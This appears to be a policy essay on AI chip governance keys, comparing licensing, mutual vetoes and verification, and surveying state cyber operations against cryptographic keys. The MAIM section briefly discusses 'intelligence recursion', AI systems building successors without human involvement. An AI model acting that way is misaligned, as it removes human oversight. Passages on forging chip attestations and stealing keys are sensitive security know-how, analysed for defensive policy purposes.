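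The root key of the internet's domain name system is rarely used. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, its operator brings it out about four times a year to approve the working keys that will sign the top level of the system for the next three months. A licensing authority could do the same, using an offline key guarded by a quorum to approve short-lived working keys, which would then sign the licences. Chips would have to check one more signature. A thief who took a working key could use it only until it expired, but the computers holding the working keys would still have to stay online, where they could be attacked.

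IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) describes the controls:

- Identical copies of the root key are in hardware security modules at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.
- Three of seven "crypto officers" must take part before a module will sign. They come from outside ICANN, its subsidiary and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.
- Each site has backups, encrypted with another key that the operator has divided among seven further outsiders. Any five can reconstruct it, and each must prove once a year that he still has his share.

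The modules never connect to a network. Kolkman (2017), one of the seven officers at Culpeper, writes in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony* that he helps open the safe-deposit box containing smartcards needed for the ceremony. He calls all these occasions "remarkably uneventful". APNIC says outsiders attend because their presence builds public trust.

Five absent officers could stop a site from signing, but not for long. The officers hold the keys to the boxes, but the smartcards stay on the operator's premises, and the policy sets every card's PIN to 11223344. If too few officers can come and time is running out, staff are to film themselves drilling the boxes open, under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025). The outsiders make secret misuse difficult, but they can't physically stop the operator from using the key. That is sensible for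 a service that has to keep running. Rival governments sharing a governance key would want more, because the state that hosted the safes could drill them too. A US Commerce Department diagram from 2008, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, shows an alternative closer to what they would need, in which several organisations each hold a share of the root key, whereas the system in use leaves the whole key with one operator.

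The arrangement kept working during the pandemic. Because travel was difficult, the operator held a ceremony in April 2020 that approved working keys for three quarters instead of one, and it did the same the following February. A regulator could similarly prepare the licences Petrie proposed in 2024 ahead of time, but nobody can do that with the ones he proposed in 2025.

Shared hardware caused trouble even in peacetime. According to slides from NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group, the operator generated a new root key in 2023 but abandoned it because the security module was at the end of its life. ICANN says the move to new modules required a new key, which the operator created in 2024. The new key began signing on 11 October 2026, only the second change of root key since 2010. ICANN had postponed the first change by a year, to 2018, because many network operators weren't ready.

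Such replacements are slow, but they give the root key an advantage over a key wired into a chip. After a theft or a total loss, the operator can create a new key and publish it for servers to adopt. The designers of Petrie's chips could only wire in the public halves of several reserve keys beforehand, which would help if the main key were destroyed but would give thieves more keys to look for.

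IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists every root key since 2010 and records no compromise, although a stolen copy that was never used would leave nothing to record. This is good evidence that a carefully run organisation can keep an important key available for 16 years, but weak evidence about a war. Both sites are in the United States at publicly known locations, so a hostile missile planner or an American president could easily find them. Destroying them, however, would achieve little, because the people who run the internet's servers could turn off signature checking and continue to look up names. Owners of locked chips could not turn off the licence check, so an enemy would have a much better reason to attack a licensing key than anyone has had to attack the root key.

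### Do manufacturers' keys already carry this risk?

Advocates of chip licensing can also reply that manufacturers already hold a dangerous key, the one that signs their firmware. CNAS notes that some firms already sell operating licences that let them deactivate certain chip features remotely, and O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock some of a chip's functions. If the industry already accepts these risks, only the danger that a governance key adds should count against it.

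This accounting is right, and it considerably helps the advocates' case on theft. In Petrie's firmware design, a thief with the manufacturer's signing key could already remove the lock, so stealing the licensing key would give him another way to do the same thing. But the signing key also lets its holder bypass the quorum. Petrie suggests that two-thirds of the approved regulators might have to sign each licence, which would mean four out of six, but whoever controls the manufacturer's one key can ignore all six. A quorum protects this design only if the manufacturer also divides control of its own key.

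The comparison is less favourable to a disablement key. To turn chips off with stolen firmware keys, an attacker must steal keys from each manufacturer whose chips he wants to stop, and must get owners to install the firmware. With a single disablement key for all manufacturers' products, one theft could expose them all, and the system would need a ready-made channel for sending the order. Manufacturers may also recover better from the theft of a firmware key. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists key revocation among the chip's security functions, so the company can presumably retire a stolen firmware key on chips whose owners cooperate.

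The argument fails for denial. A chip with valid firmware runs without further signatures, and if Intel lost the key behind its On Demand licences, customers would presumably be unable to buy extra functions, but their processors would still work. Neither precedent involves a whole data centre stopping because somebody far away can no longer sign, so almost all of that danger would be new with a licensing key.

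## A mutual veto on computing power, or verification without a power to disable

A key could also give rival governments leverage over each other. Aarne and Petrie describe a "mutual veto", in which each bloc of states can disable much of the other's AI computing power, most simply by refusing to renew the licences that its chips need. They don't expect the blocs to use it regularly. It is meant to give a bloc that is falling behind in AI the bargaining power to get the leader to slow down or share its technology.

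One alternative to a mutual veto is verification alone, which gives nobody the power to disable chips and leaves enforcement to governments. An intelligence service would gain very different things by breaking into these two systems.

### How each bloc could hold a veto

Aarne and Petrie don't specify who would sign which licences, and there are at least two possibilities. Under joint licensing, every chip needs a signature from both blocs. Under cross-licensing, each bloc signs only for the other's chips.

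| Event | Joint licensing | Cross-licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc A refuses to sign | Chips stop in both blocs | Bloc B's chips stop |
| An outsider destroys A's key | Chips stop in both blocs | Bloc B's chips stop |
| B steals a copy of A's key | B can run its own chips without A's consent, and can still stop A's | B can run its own chips without A's consent, and can still stop A's |

Under joint licensing, a bloc that refuses to sign stops its own chips as well as the other bloc's, so it harms itself by carrying out the threat. The bloc with fewer chips has less to lose, which suits a scheme meant to help whoever is behind. Under cross-licensing, a bloc that refuses loses nothing until the other bloc refuses in return.

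In both designs, B's chips depend on A's key, so B would be foolish to destroy that key without first copying it. But a secret copy would free B from A's veto while leaving A subject to B's. B could make the copy in peacetime, and A might not learn that its veto had failed until it tried to use it. Each bloc would have a standing reason to steal the other's key, even if neither wanted a war.

A veto over all chips would also affect hospitals and banks. Aarne and Petrie mention a narrower veto that would cover only large new deployments of existing models and training runs that advance the frontier, though it would be harder to build. They also suggest separating chips used for AI research from chips that run finished systems, and applying the veto only to the research chips.

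*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms from published research. It places shared approval of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative", because nobody has built a prototype. It also lists as an open question what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond. If the chips keep running, a government can escape the veto by blocking the other bloc's messages, but if they stop, anyone who can silence a signatory can use that signatory's veto.

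### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Aarne and Petrie call the mutual veto a less explosive variant, "both literally and figuratively", of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes MAIM as a form of deterrence in which a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from a covert cyberattack to a military strike on a data centre.

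Six months later, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Khoja defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They start from superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it to itself might develop weapons fast enough to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and the rivals couldn't rely on a promise that it would not. But the rivals could disrupt the project, because the hardware fills data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A government that knows this should hesitate to begin. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement.

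Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. David Abecassis objects that recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. The speed of recursion also matters for a veto, because a veto takes effect only as existing licences run out.

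Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues argue that a government that gives in to a MAIM threat loses its AI project, roughly what it would lose if the rival carried out the threat, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still be useful, since it might push the government towards less dangerous methods, and protecting the project against sabotage would use up resources. This concedes a good deal, because slowing a rival down is not the same as deterring it. A veto is an even milder punishment, since the target can use its chips again once the two sides settle, but it could stop the work while they argued, provided the lock held.

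Other critics say that MAIM lacks the features that make nuclear deterrence work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a formal model comparing the two. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is large enough, and the prize required grows with the destructiveness of the war and the chance that the victim can still retaliate. In a race to artificial general intelligence, the model assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser has no credible way to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison unhelpful because MAIM relies on pre-emption, in which rivals disrupt the project before it succeeds and need neither retaliate nor prove who was responsible. A mutual veto would bring back a kind of retaliation, since a bloc whose chips had stopped could still withhold licences from the other, but only if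 its own signing service had survived and nobody had copied its key.

Rehman and colleagues also fear that a government might attack too early because it overestimated a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence. They think MAIM would reduce it through verification, talks about red lines and an "escalation ladder", a series of steps that each side understands in advance. They also think states would prepare sabotage anyway, because intelligence officers "do not need much excuse" to spy on a rival's AI projects, and nor do military cyber units to develop attacks on data centres.

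Advocates of a mutual veto can't use this defence. Data centres are vulnerable whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, but a governance key would be a new vulnerability that governments chose to create.

### Would using the veto count as an attack?

A refusal to sign resembles a trade sanction more than an air strike in that it destroys no buildings, kills nobody directly and, under a treaty, would have the target's prior consent. But if the chips also ran the target's banks, hospitals or military logistics, its leaders would judge the refusal by the damage it did, and they might respond before its legal status was settled.

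Rehman and colleagues call MAIM threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance provoked the threats, and they expect international norms to adapt as officials grasp the stakes. But the target would also have to see the threats as self-defence, and a government that considered its own training run harmless or defensive would not.

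The cause of a shutdown might also be unclear, since a failed signing centre or a cut connection would stop the chips just as a deliberate refusal would. A bloc whose equipment had broken down would then have to convince a frightened rival that it hadn't used its veto.

If both sides expect that refusing licences would start a war, a threat to refuse them is only as believable as a threat to start a war. It might be believable if a bloc thought its rival was about to achieve superintelligence and that its own survival was at stake. It would be much less believable in a dispute over access to technology, which is one of the purposes Aarne and Petrie have in mind. A veto confined to research chips would be less risky to use, because the immediate result would be a delay. A bloc could also begin by refusing licences to a few data centres, which would let it escalate in steps.

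The blocs would first have to agree to a mutual veto. Ansari calls remote disablement a "single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states will find unacceptable, and adds that nobody has designed a detailed way to share the authority. Aarne and Petrie admit that the leading state would give up a large technological advantage. That state would much rather offer what they call a sovereignty guarantee, a promise that its AI will not threaten other states, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. This promise would be extremely hard to verify, and by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the weaker states might be too far behind to object.

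### Proof without a switch

In a verification-based agreement, states would use signed evidence from their chips to show each other that they were keeping to agreed limits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how a flexHEG would produce this evidence. A "guarantee processor" shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and handles everything that passes between the chip and the outside world. Processors in many machines could combine their records to prove that a developer had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. The owner could refuse to provide proof, and other states would then have to respond with sanctions, a ban on chip sales or an end to their own restraint.

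The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety defends a simpler kind of verification in *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics of the bill of that name. Location checks can place a chip to within about 50 miles, but the software that makes them can't switch the chip off or slow it down, so a chip keeps working after someone moves it. The reply overstates the bill, which doesn't forbid kill switches, but the technical point is sound. An intruder who could only send location pings couldn't disable any chips.

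That reassurance doesn't apply to every flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install new firmware every three months or so, and block the chip if they don't receive it. The key that signs the firmware would then act as a licensing key, and destroying it would stop the chips within months, even under an agreement described as verification only. Leaving out the deadline would remove this danger, but owners could then keep using old firmware with known flaws. A later update might also turn a processor that verifies into one that enforces rules, unless the hardware made that impossible.

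The designers do take such a precaution elsewhere. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a mechanism erases the chip's secrets and, optionally, destroys its ability to work. They keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

### A failure that binds only one side

A state could abandon a verification-based agreement overnight, while chips with built-in rules would keep enforcing them. Aarne and Petrie still think verification would probably be more stable, if it could address the risks that led to the agreement.

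Aarne and Petrie worry about a "catastrophic one-sided failure". Suppose that chips accept new rules only when every major state has signed them, and that one state secretly finds a flaw that lets it remove the restrictions on large numbers of its own chips. When the other states find out, they want to lift the restrictions on their chips to catch up, but the cheating state withholds its signature. If the existing rules expire and one state's refusal is enough to prevent an extension, the cheating state can shut its rivals' chips down completely. Aarne and Petrie say that even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make these agreements unacceptable to many important states. A stolen key would create the same kind of disadvantage under a mutual veto.

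With verification alone, the other states' chips are never locked, so those states can respond as soon as they detect a violation, and the violator has less time to build a lead. But everyone then has a great deal of unrestricted computing power and may immediately use it for the dangerous methods they had agreed to avoid. Built-in rules would be safer if a state could win, or cause a catastrophe, by breaking the limits for only a few hours. Aarne and Petrie don't find that plausible at present, but if Abecassis is right that recursion could take only days, that is uncomfortably close to a few hours.

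### The two-bloc model

Aarne and Petrie test the stability of agreements with a simple game between two blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. Winning an AI race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first bloc to defect would win if it didn't, then defecting is worth, on average,

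W × (1 − c) × p

and the agreement holds as long as this is less than 1. With W at 1.5 and c at 10%, p must be below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. The main text rounds this to 75%.

The main text also states one of the assumptions backwards. It has both sides valuing victory at no less than 1.5 times the status quo, but the calculation in the appendix treats 1.5 as a maximum. Only a maximum makes sense, because the more a bloc values winning, the more it gains by defecting. The 10% is a minimum and the 74% a ceiling. Other values give quite different results:

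| Value of winning (W) | Risk of catastrophe (c) | Agreement holds if the first defector's chance of winning (p) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

If victory is worth three times the status quo, a bloc would gain by defecting even with no head start and only an even chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie set the value of victory at 1.5 times the status quo as a compromise. They reason that a state that cared little about further gains would put it near 1, while one that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put it between 2 and 10. The conclusion therefore holds only if governments are fairly content with what they have.

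The 10% figure is also a judgement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise the survey's figure because they expect a race without coordination to be more dangerous and because they count lesser disasters, such as a great-power war. But a government would act on its own leaders' estimate, which could be far lower than the researchers'.

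The appendix also misstates the condition under which an agreement is stable whatever the defector's odds. It gives c > 1/W, but the correct condition from the inequality is c > 1 − 1/W. For a bloc that values victory at four times the status quo, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 75%, not 25%. The error doesn't affect the 74% result, but it makes agreements look far too stable when W is large.

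Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat defeat by a rival as no better than destruction. If a bloc valued defeat at half as much as the status quo, the limit on p would fall from 74% to 61%. They also treat every violation as a complete break, although refusing one inspection is very different from running a secret data centre. The model leaves out false alarms, so it cannot show what happens when a state abandons the agreement over a violation that never took place.

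Persuading the leader to join is harder. If it values victory at 1.5 and expects to win a race with 80% probability, it will sign only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 17%. The weaker side could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader.

The comparison between the two kinds of agreement depends less on these numbers. Whatever victory is worth, an agreement is more stable if the first defector gains a smaller head start. Quick detection followed by an immediate response should keep p close to 50%, provided the evidence is genuine.

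### Seals instead of locks

Ansari argues that hardware for this purpose should be tamper-evident but needn't be tamper-proof. Like the seals used by international nuclear inspectors, it should show traces if a state interferes with it. Ansari distinguishes attackers by their capabilities. Companies trying to avoid licence fees or reporting duties would mostly exploit weak software. Well-funded non-state groups could extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use, or disrupt its checks by briefly changing its voltage. States have laboratories that can open a chip and rewire its circuits, but they can't do this to thousands of chips at a reasonable cost. Ansari therefore wants protection that makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and makes cheating by states detectable.

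A state could compromise many chips at once by planting a flaw in the design or at the factory. To guard against this, Aarne and Petrie propose extensively examining a random sample of perhaps one in 1,000 finished devices. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of picking at least one would be 63%, and with 5,000 it would be over 99%. The examiners would still have to recognise the flaw.

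A broken seal is useful if the remedy is political, because inspectors can report it and governments can decide what to do. A seal is much less useful on a lock, because the lock has already failed by the time anyone finds the damage. Ansari's standard therefore suits verification better than it suits a licensing system that must hold during a war. It also requires inspectors to have access to the chips, and a government preparing for war could expel them.

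### Missing chips and forged proof

Verification leaves smuggled chips running. *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, and location pings could have reported many of them missing without affecting their operation. A government could also secretly install chips in its own data centre and claim to have lost them. That claim is believable only if chips disappear fairly often, so better tracking would make it harder to use. Aarne and Petrie's other remedy, refusing licences to the missing chips, would bring back the licensing key.

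States that can't switch off a hidden data centre may turn to force. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to use their intelligence agencies to look for secret facilities, as they have done with nuclear weapons programmes. One example they give is Operation Outside the Box, in which Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007.

Spies would also have a new target, because anyone who could forge the proof that the agreement depends on would benefit. A state that extracted the private keys from a thousand of its chips could put them in an ordinary server at the registered address. The server would answer the location pings while the chips were used elsewhere, though an inspector who asked to see the chips would find them missing. Breaking into the manufacturer's record of which keys belong to genuine chips would be more efficient. An intruder who could add entries to that record could register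 chips that don't exist and make an empty data centre appear full.

An intelligence agency could also forge evidence to incriminate a rival. If it held keys from the rival's chips, it might produce signed evidence that those chips had taken part in a forbidden training run. The accused government would deny it, but so would a guilty one, and other governments would have to decide quickly whether to keep restraining themselves.

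## Would intelligence services prepare attacks on the key, and could they succeed?

Foreign spies would have a reason to break into any system that governs AI chips, if only to learn who owns how many. A key that can stop the chips would also interest military planners. The great powers have spent decades looking for ways to paralyse each other's nuclear command and control systems. A governance key is a less valuable target than those systems, but it may be much easier to reach.

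A nuclear threat depends not only on warheads but also on satellites and radars that can detect an attack, leaders who can learn of it and decide what to do, and crews in submarines, bombers and missile silos who can receive an order and recognise it as genuine. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) describes the standard for such a system as "always-never". The weapons must always be ready when the legitimate leaders give an order, and nobody else may ever be able to use them. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. For instance, locks that prevent an unauthorised launch give an enemy more ways to keep the weapons from being used. A governance key involves the same conflict, because its lawful holders must always be able to sign with it and a thief must never be able to. Quorum signing is one way to balance these requirements.

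An enemy who broke the "always" half at the right moment might prevent retaliation altogether. In *The Three-Body Problem*, a study of US nuclear command, Edelman (2026) discusses a "decapitation" attack that would kill the president and his successors and disrupt communications. He says this is probably "the only imaginable route to decisive victory in nuclear war". Russia and China have tested weapons that can destroy satellites, though Edelman doesn't treat this as proof that either intends such an attack.

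### Canopy Wing

One of the few public accounts of a plan against nuclear command concerns Canopy Wing, a secret American programme that reportedly dates from the early 1980s. An East German intelligence officer obtained classified documents about it, allegedly from a source in NATO. According to Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, the documents described several ways of crippling Soviet command:

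- short-circuiting communications and weapons with microscopic carbon fibres
- jamming communications immediately before an attack, so that the Soviet Union could not strike back
- destroying command bunkers with precision-guided weapons
- using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and to the Soviet submarine fleet

Jamming corresponds to denial of a governance key, and the simulated voices to signing with a stolen one.

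All of this comes from East German intelligence, so it warrants some caution. Gartzke and Lindsay call the details sketchy but find them consistent with other American programmes of the time. Warsaw Pact officials evidently believed the details, and Lindsay quotes their reaction that the programme "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". Moscow already feared a surprise strike on its leaders. From 1981 to 1989 the Soviet and East German foreign intelligence services worked together on Project RYaN, a system for detecting signs of an imminent Western attack, as Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe in *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

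Washington did not use Canopy Wing as a threat. Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) explains that the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily once they knew of them, and may have done so in the mid-1980s. An agency that had broken into a signing service would have the same reason to keep quiet. It would have less to fear from discovery if it had already copied a key whose public half the manufacturer had wired into the chips, because the owners could not then replace that key.

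Gartzke and Lindsay also doubt that the United States would have used such a jamming programme without also striking the Soviet missiles. Soviet commanders, expecting an attack, would eventually have restored their communications, and the repairs would have made much of the American intelligence worthless. Knocking a licensing service offline for a few days would be similarly pointless unless the attacker had a plan for using that time. Destroying every copy of the key is different because the damage would last.

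### How the two targets compare

| | Nuclear command and control | Governance key |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success | Could prevent nuclear retaliation, but only if the attack is almost complete | Could stop or free many AI chips, but leaves the enemy's nuclear weapons intact |
| Access points | Many sensors, command posts and communication links | A few signing sites, plus the software and suppliers they share |
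| Contact with commercial networks | Limited, with much old and specialised equipment | Constant for a licensing key, very little for a disablement key kept offline |
| Backups | Alternative command posts, aircraft and several means of communication | Spare keys and stored licences, if the designers allow them |
| Reversibility | Operators can often repair a network, but nobody can recall a missile | Operators can restore a service, but not a wired-in licensing key after losing every copy |

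Disabling a rival's AI chips would be worth far less than disabling its nuclear weapons, because the rival could still destroy the attacker's cities. But the attacker would also risk much less. A failed attempt to disarm a nuclear power could end in the attacker's destruction, whereas a government whose spy was caught copying a governance key in peacetime would probably face expulsions and sanctions. A government too cautious to tamper with its rival's nuclear command might therefore still try to obtain the key.

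Military planners would also have to decide what sort of target the key was. Long (2017) divides the targets of cyberattacks into "counterforce", meaning military assets, and "countervalue", meaning other things a state values, such as factories and banks. One key could govern chips in both categories. It would be useful both for weakening an army and for hurting an economy, so more than one part of a government might ask for access.

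A governance key offers an attacker fewer places to break in than a nuclear command system does, but a single success may be enough. In nuclear command, each radar or relay station is another place to break in, but an attacker who wants to prevent retaliation has to disable nearly all of the routes by which an order could travel.

The age of nuclear systems also protects them. Until 2019 the main American system for sending launch orders used floppy disks from the 1970s, and Edelman notes that such equipment can be much less exposed to network attacks than newer systems. A licensing service, by contrast, would have to exchange messages with commercial data centres around the world through ordinary computers with the usual security flaws.

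Backups are expensive. The US Air Force and Navy maintain airborne command posts because, according to Edelman, adversaries know where the fixed ones are and would probably destroy them. Accidents and bird strikes have still taken some of the aircraft out of service. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of modernising American nuclear command at $154 billion over ten years. An AI regulator seems very unlikely to spend even a tenth of that on its signing service.

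### Volt Typhoon

The best evidence that states prepare such attacks in peacetime comes from American power, water and telephone companies. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI warned about a Chinese state-sponsored group known as Volt Typhoon. Their joint advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), confirmed that the group had entered the networks of organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. The hackers avoided notice by using the victims' own administrative tools, so their activity looked like routine maintenance.

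CISA and its partners concluded that the group was pre-positioning, or gaining hidden access now so that it could disrupt services in a major crisis or war with the United States. They based this partly on the choice of victims, which they judged didn't fit ordinary espionage. A small water company, for example, has few secrets worth stealing. The hackers had also taken diagrams of industrial control equipment, which someone would need in order to damage it. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told Congress that China wanted to cause panic and weaken Americans' will to resist. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, link the campaign to a possible conflict over Taiwan.

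Nobody has found an order from Beijing to shut off water supplies, so the purpose of the intrusions remains an inference by the US government. China denies the American account. A foreign ministry spokesman called the claims extremely irresponsible and accused the United States of carrying out cyberattacks itself, according to *FBI*, in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice. However, *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (Volz, The Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that Chinese officials privately linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Their remarks were indirect, but the Americans present took them as both an admission and a warning.

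More recent official findings mostly describe espionage. In August 2026 the FBI and the Justice Department exposed QTFY, a group they say has worked for the Chinese state since 2018. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* lists the Federal Reserve and the Department of Energy among QTFY's targets. In September 2024 the group used previously unknown software flaws to enter three national laboratories and an American maker of security devices. In October 2026 the FBI and the Justice Department seized seven domains used by hackers they tied to Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company. Zhang (2026), in *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure*, reports that the company's hacking tools had stayed accessible after the FBI broke up a network of more than 200,000 infected devices two years earlier.

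A case that CISA described in December 2025 is closer to the theft of a governance key. Chinese state hackers installed a back door called Brickstorm in one organisation's network in April 2024 and kept it for about 17 months. They also broke into the server that authenticates users and exported its cryptographic keys. A CISA official quoted in Briefly's *PRC spies Brickstromed their way into critical US networks* said Chinese hackers were seeking "long term access, disruption, and potential sabotage". The same intrusion can serve both spying and sabotage, and defenders often can't tell which the intruder intended.

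Volt Typhoon has apparently kept operating despite being exposed. In October 2026 private researchers described "Silent Train", a network of hacked devices that the group replaced so quickly that defenders struggled to follow it. In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, Kapko (2026) reports that the group used it to enter hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. In *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, DiMolfetta (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Energy Department facilities were among those affected. The US government has not issued these findings itself.

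The United States prepares attacks as well. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe an NSA programme, Sentry Eagle, that combined network attack, code-breaking and cooperation with the CIA. Governments that prepare attacks on water companies would probably also prepare them against a key that could stop a large share of a rival's AI chips.

### Four services that went after keys

Volt Typhoon is evidence of an intention to disrupt more than of an ability to steal cryptographic secrets, because the water companies it targeted hold no master key. Intelligence services have stolen such secrets in other cases, usually to read other people's messages.

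**RSA SecurID (2011).** The American security company RSA sold small devices that displayed a new login code every minute. Each device calculated its codes from a secret number, or "seed", and RSA kept a copy of every seed. Hackers sent RSA employees an infected spreadsheet, moved through the network and stole seeds. RSA later confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, the US arms manufacturer, and offered to replace customers' devices. The head of the NSA told the Senate in 2012 that China was responsible. *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* (Greenberg, 2021) describes how RSA had tried to isolate the server that stored the seeds, but kept a connection to it so that staff could prepare customers' orders.

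**Gemalto (2010–2011).** Every SIM card contains a secret key that protects the phone's connection to the network. *The Great SIM Heist* (Scahill and Begley, 2015) used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had broken into Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, and collected keys in bulk as the company sent them to telephone operators. With the keys, the agencies could decrypt recorded calls without asking anyone's permission. Gemalto investigated and said the two agencies had probably attacked it, but that they had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. How much they took is still disputed.

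**Microsoft (2023).** Hackers whom US officials link to China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in. They forged tokens with it and read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, for at least six weeks. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The department's own staff noticed the intrusion. China denied involvement. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), called the intrusion preventable and found that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had got the key. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it, but the company replaced such keys by hand and had stopped in 2021 after the procedure caused a major outage.

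**Crypto AG (1970–2018).** The CIA and its West German counterpart secretly bought this Swiss maker of cipher machines, so they didn't need to steal from it. *The Intelligence Coup of the Century* (Miller, 2020), which draws on a classified CIA history, describes how they weakened the machines to read many customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought the machines. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Swiss intelligence had known about the operation since 1993. The Soviet Union and China never became customers, which limited what the CIA could learn about its main rivals.

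Microsoft's key most resembles a licensing key, because it signed passes that other computers accepted as permission. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys after the outage, so its services still accepted this key's signature long after the company should have retired it. An authority whose chips stop when it can't sign would be under even more pressure to put off anything that might interrupt the service. The Crypto AG case raises a different problem, which is trust in the manufacturer. Moscow and Beijing could refuse to buy a Western cipher machine, but blocs that share a governance key have to trust some of the same hardware, and each would have reason to wonder who really owned the company that made it. *Major Concerns About Microelectronics* (Annett, Hanson and Giordano, 2025) raises a similar fear about undocumented communication devices in Chinese-made solar equipment, which it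 calls "a latent kill switch", although finding such a device doesn't establish that anyone intended to use it that way.

All four operations were espionage. The best-known sabotage operation that relied on stolen keys is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its makers signed parts of the worm with private keys belonging to two Taiwanese technology companies, so that Windows would accept those parts as legitimate software. The keys only got the worm past that check, and its makers still had to learn in detail how the centrifuges worked. A thief with a disablement key could skip most of that work, because the chip's designers would already have built the shutdown mechanism.

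### Keeping a top intelligence service out

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024), examines how to protect AI model weights from attackers of this calibre. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone would need them to run a copy. The study identifies 38 distinct ways to steal them and defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker.

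| Level | Attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider |
| SL4 | A leading state service on an ordinary operation, with about 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top state service on one of its highest priorities, with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion |

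A key that could halt much of a rival's AI computing power would surely justify a highest-priority operation, so its holders should aim for SL5. Nevo and colleagues concluded that no AI company could yet reach that level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. They recommended completely isolated networks and new hardware that would let people use a model without being able to copy it. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has since been working on a practical standard.

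Some of this is easier for a key than for a model. Weights can fill terabytes and have to be loaded onto many chips at once, whereas a key can stay inside one security module that signs without revealing it. RAND's proposed hardware for weights imitates these modules. Nevo and colleagues suggest limiting how fast data can leave a building, so that a thief would need months to extract a model, but this would not stop the theft of a private key, which may be only 32 bytes long.

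A disablement key kept offline in several guarded vaults could perhaps come close to SL5. A licensing key could not meet SL5's requirement for complete isolation, because it has to sign around the clock.

#### People with access

Isolation also doesn't protect against people with authorized access. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union the secret settings of American cipher machines from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. When he retired from the Navy, he recruited a friend who still had access. James Hall, a US Army signals intelligence analyst in Germany, sold code secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union from 1983 until he was caught in 1988.

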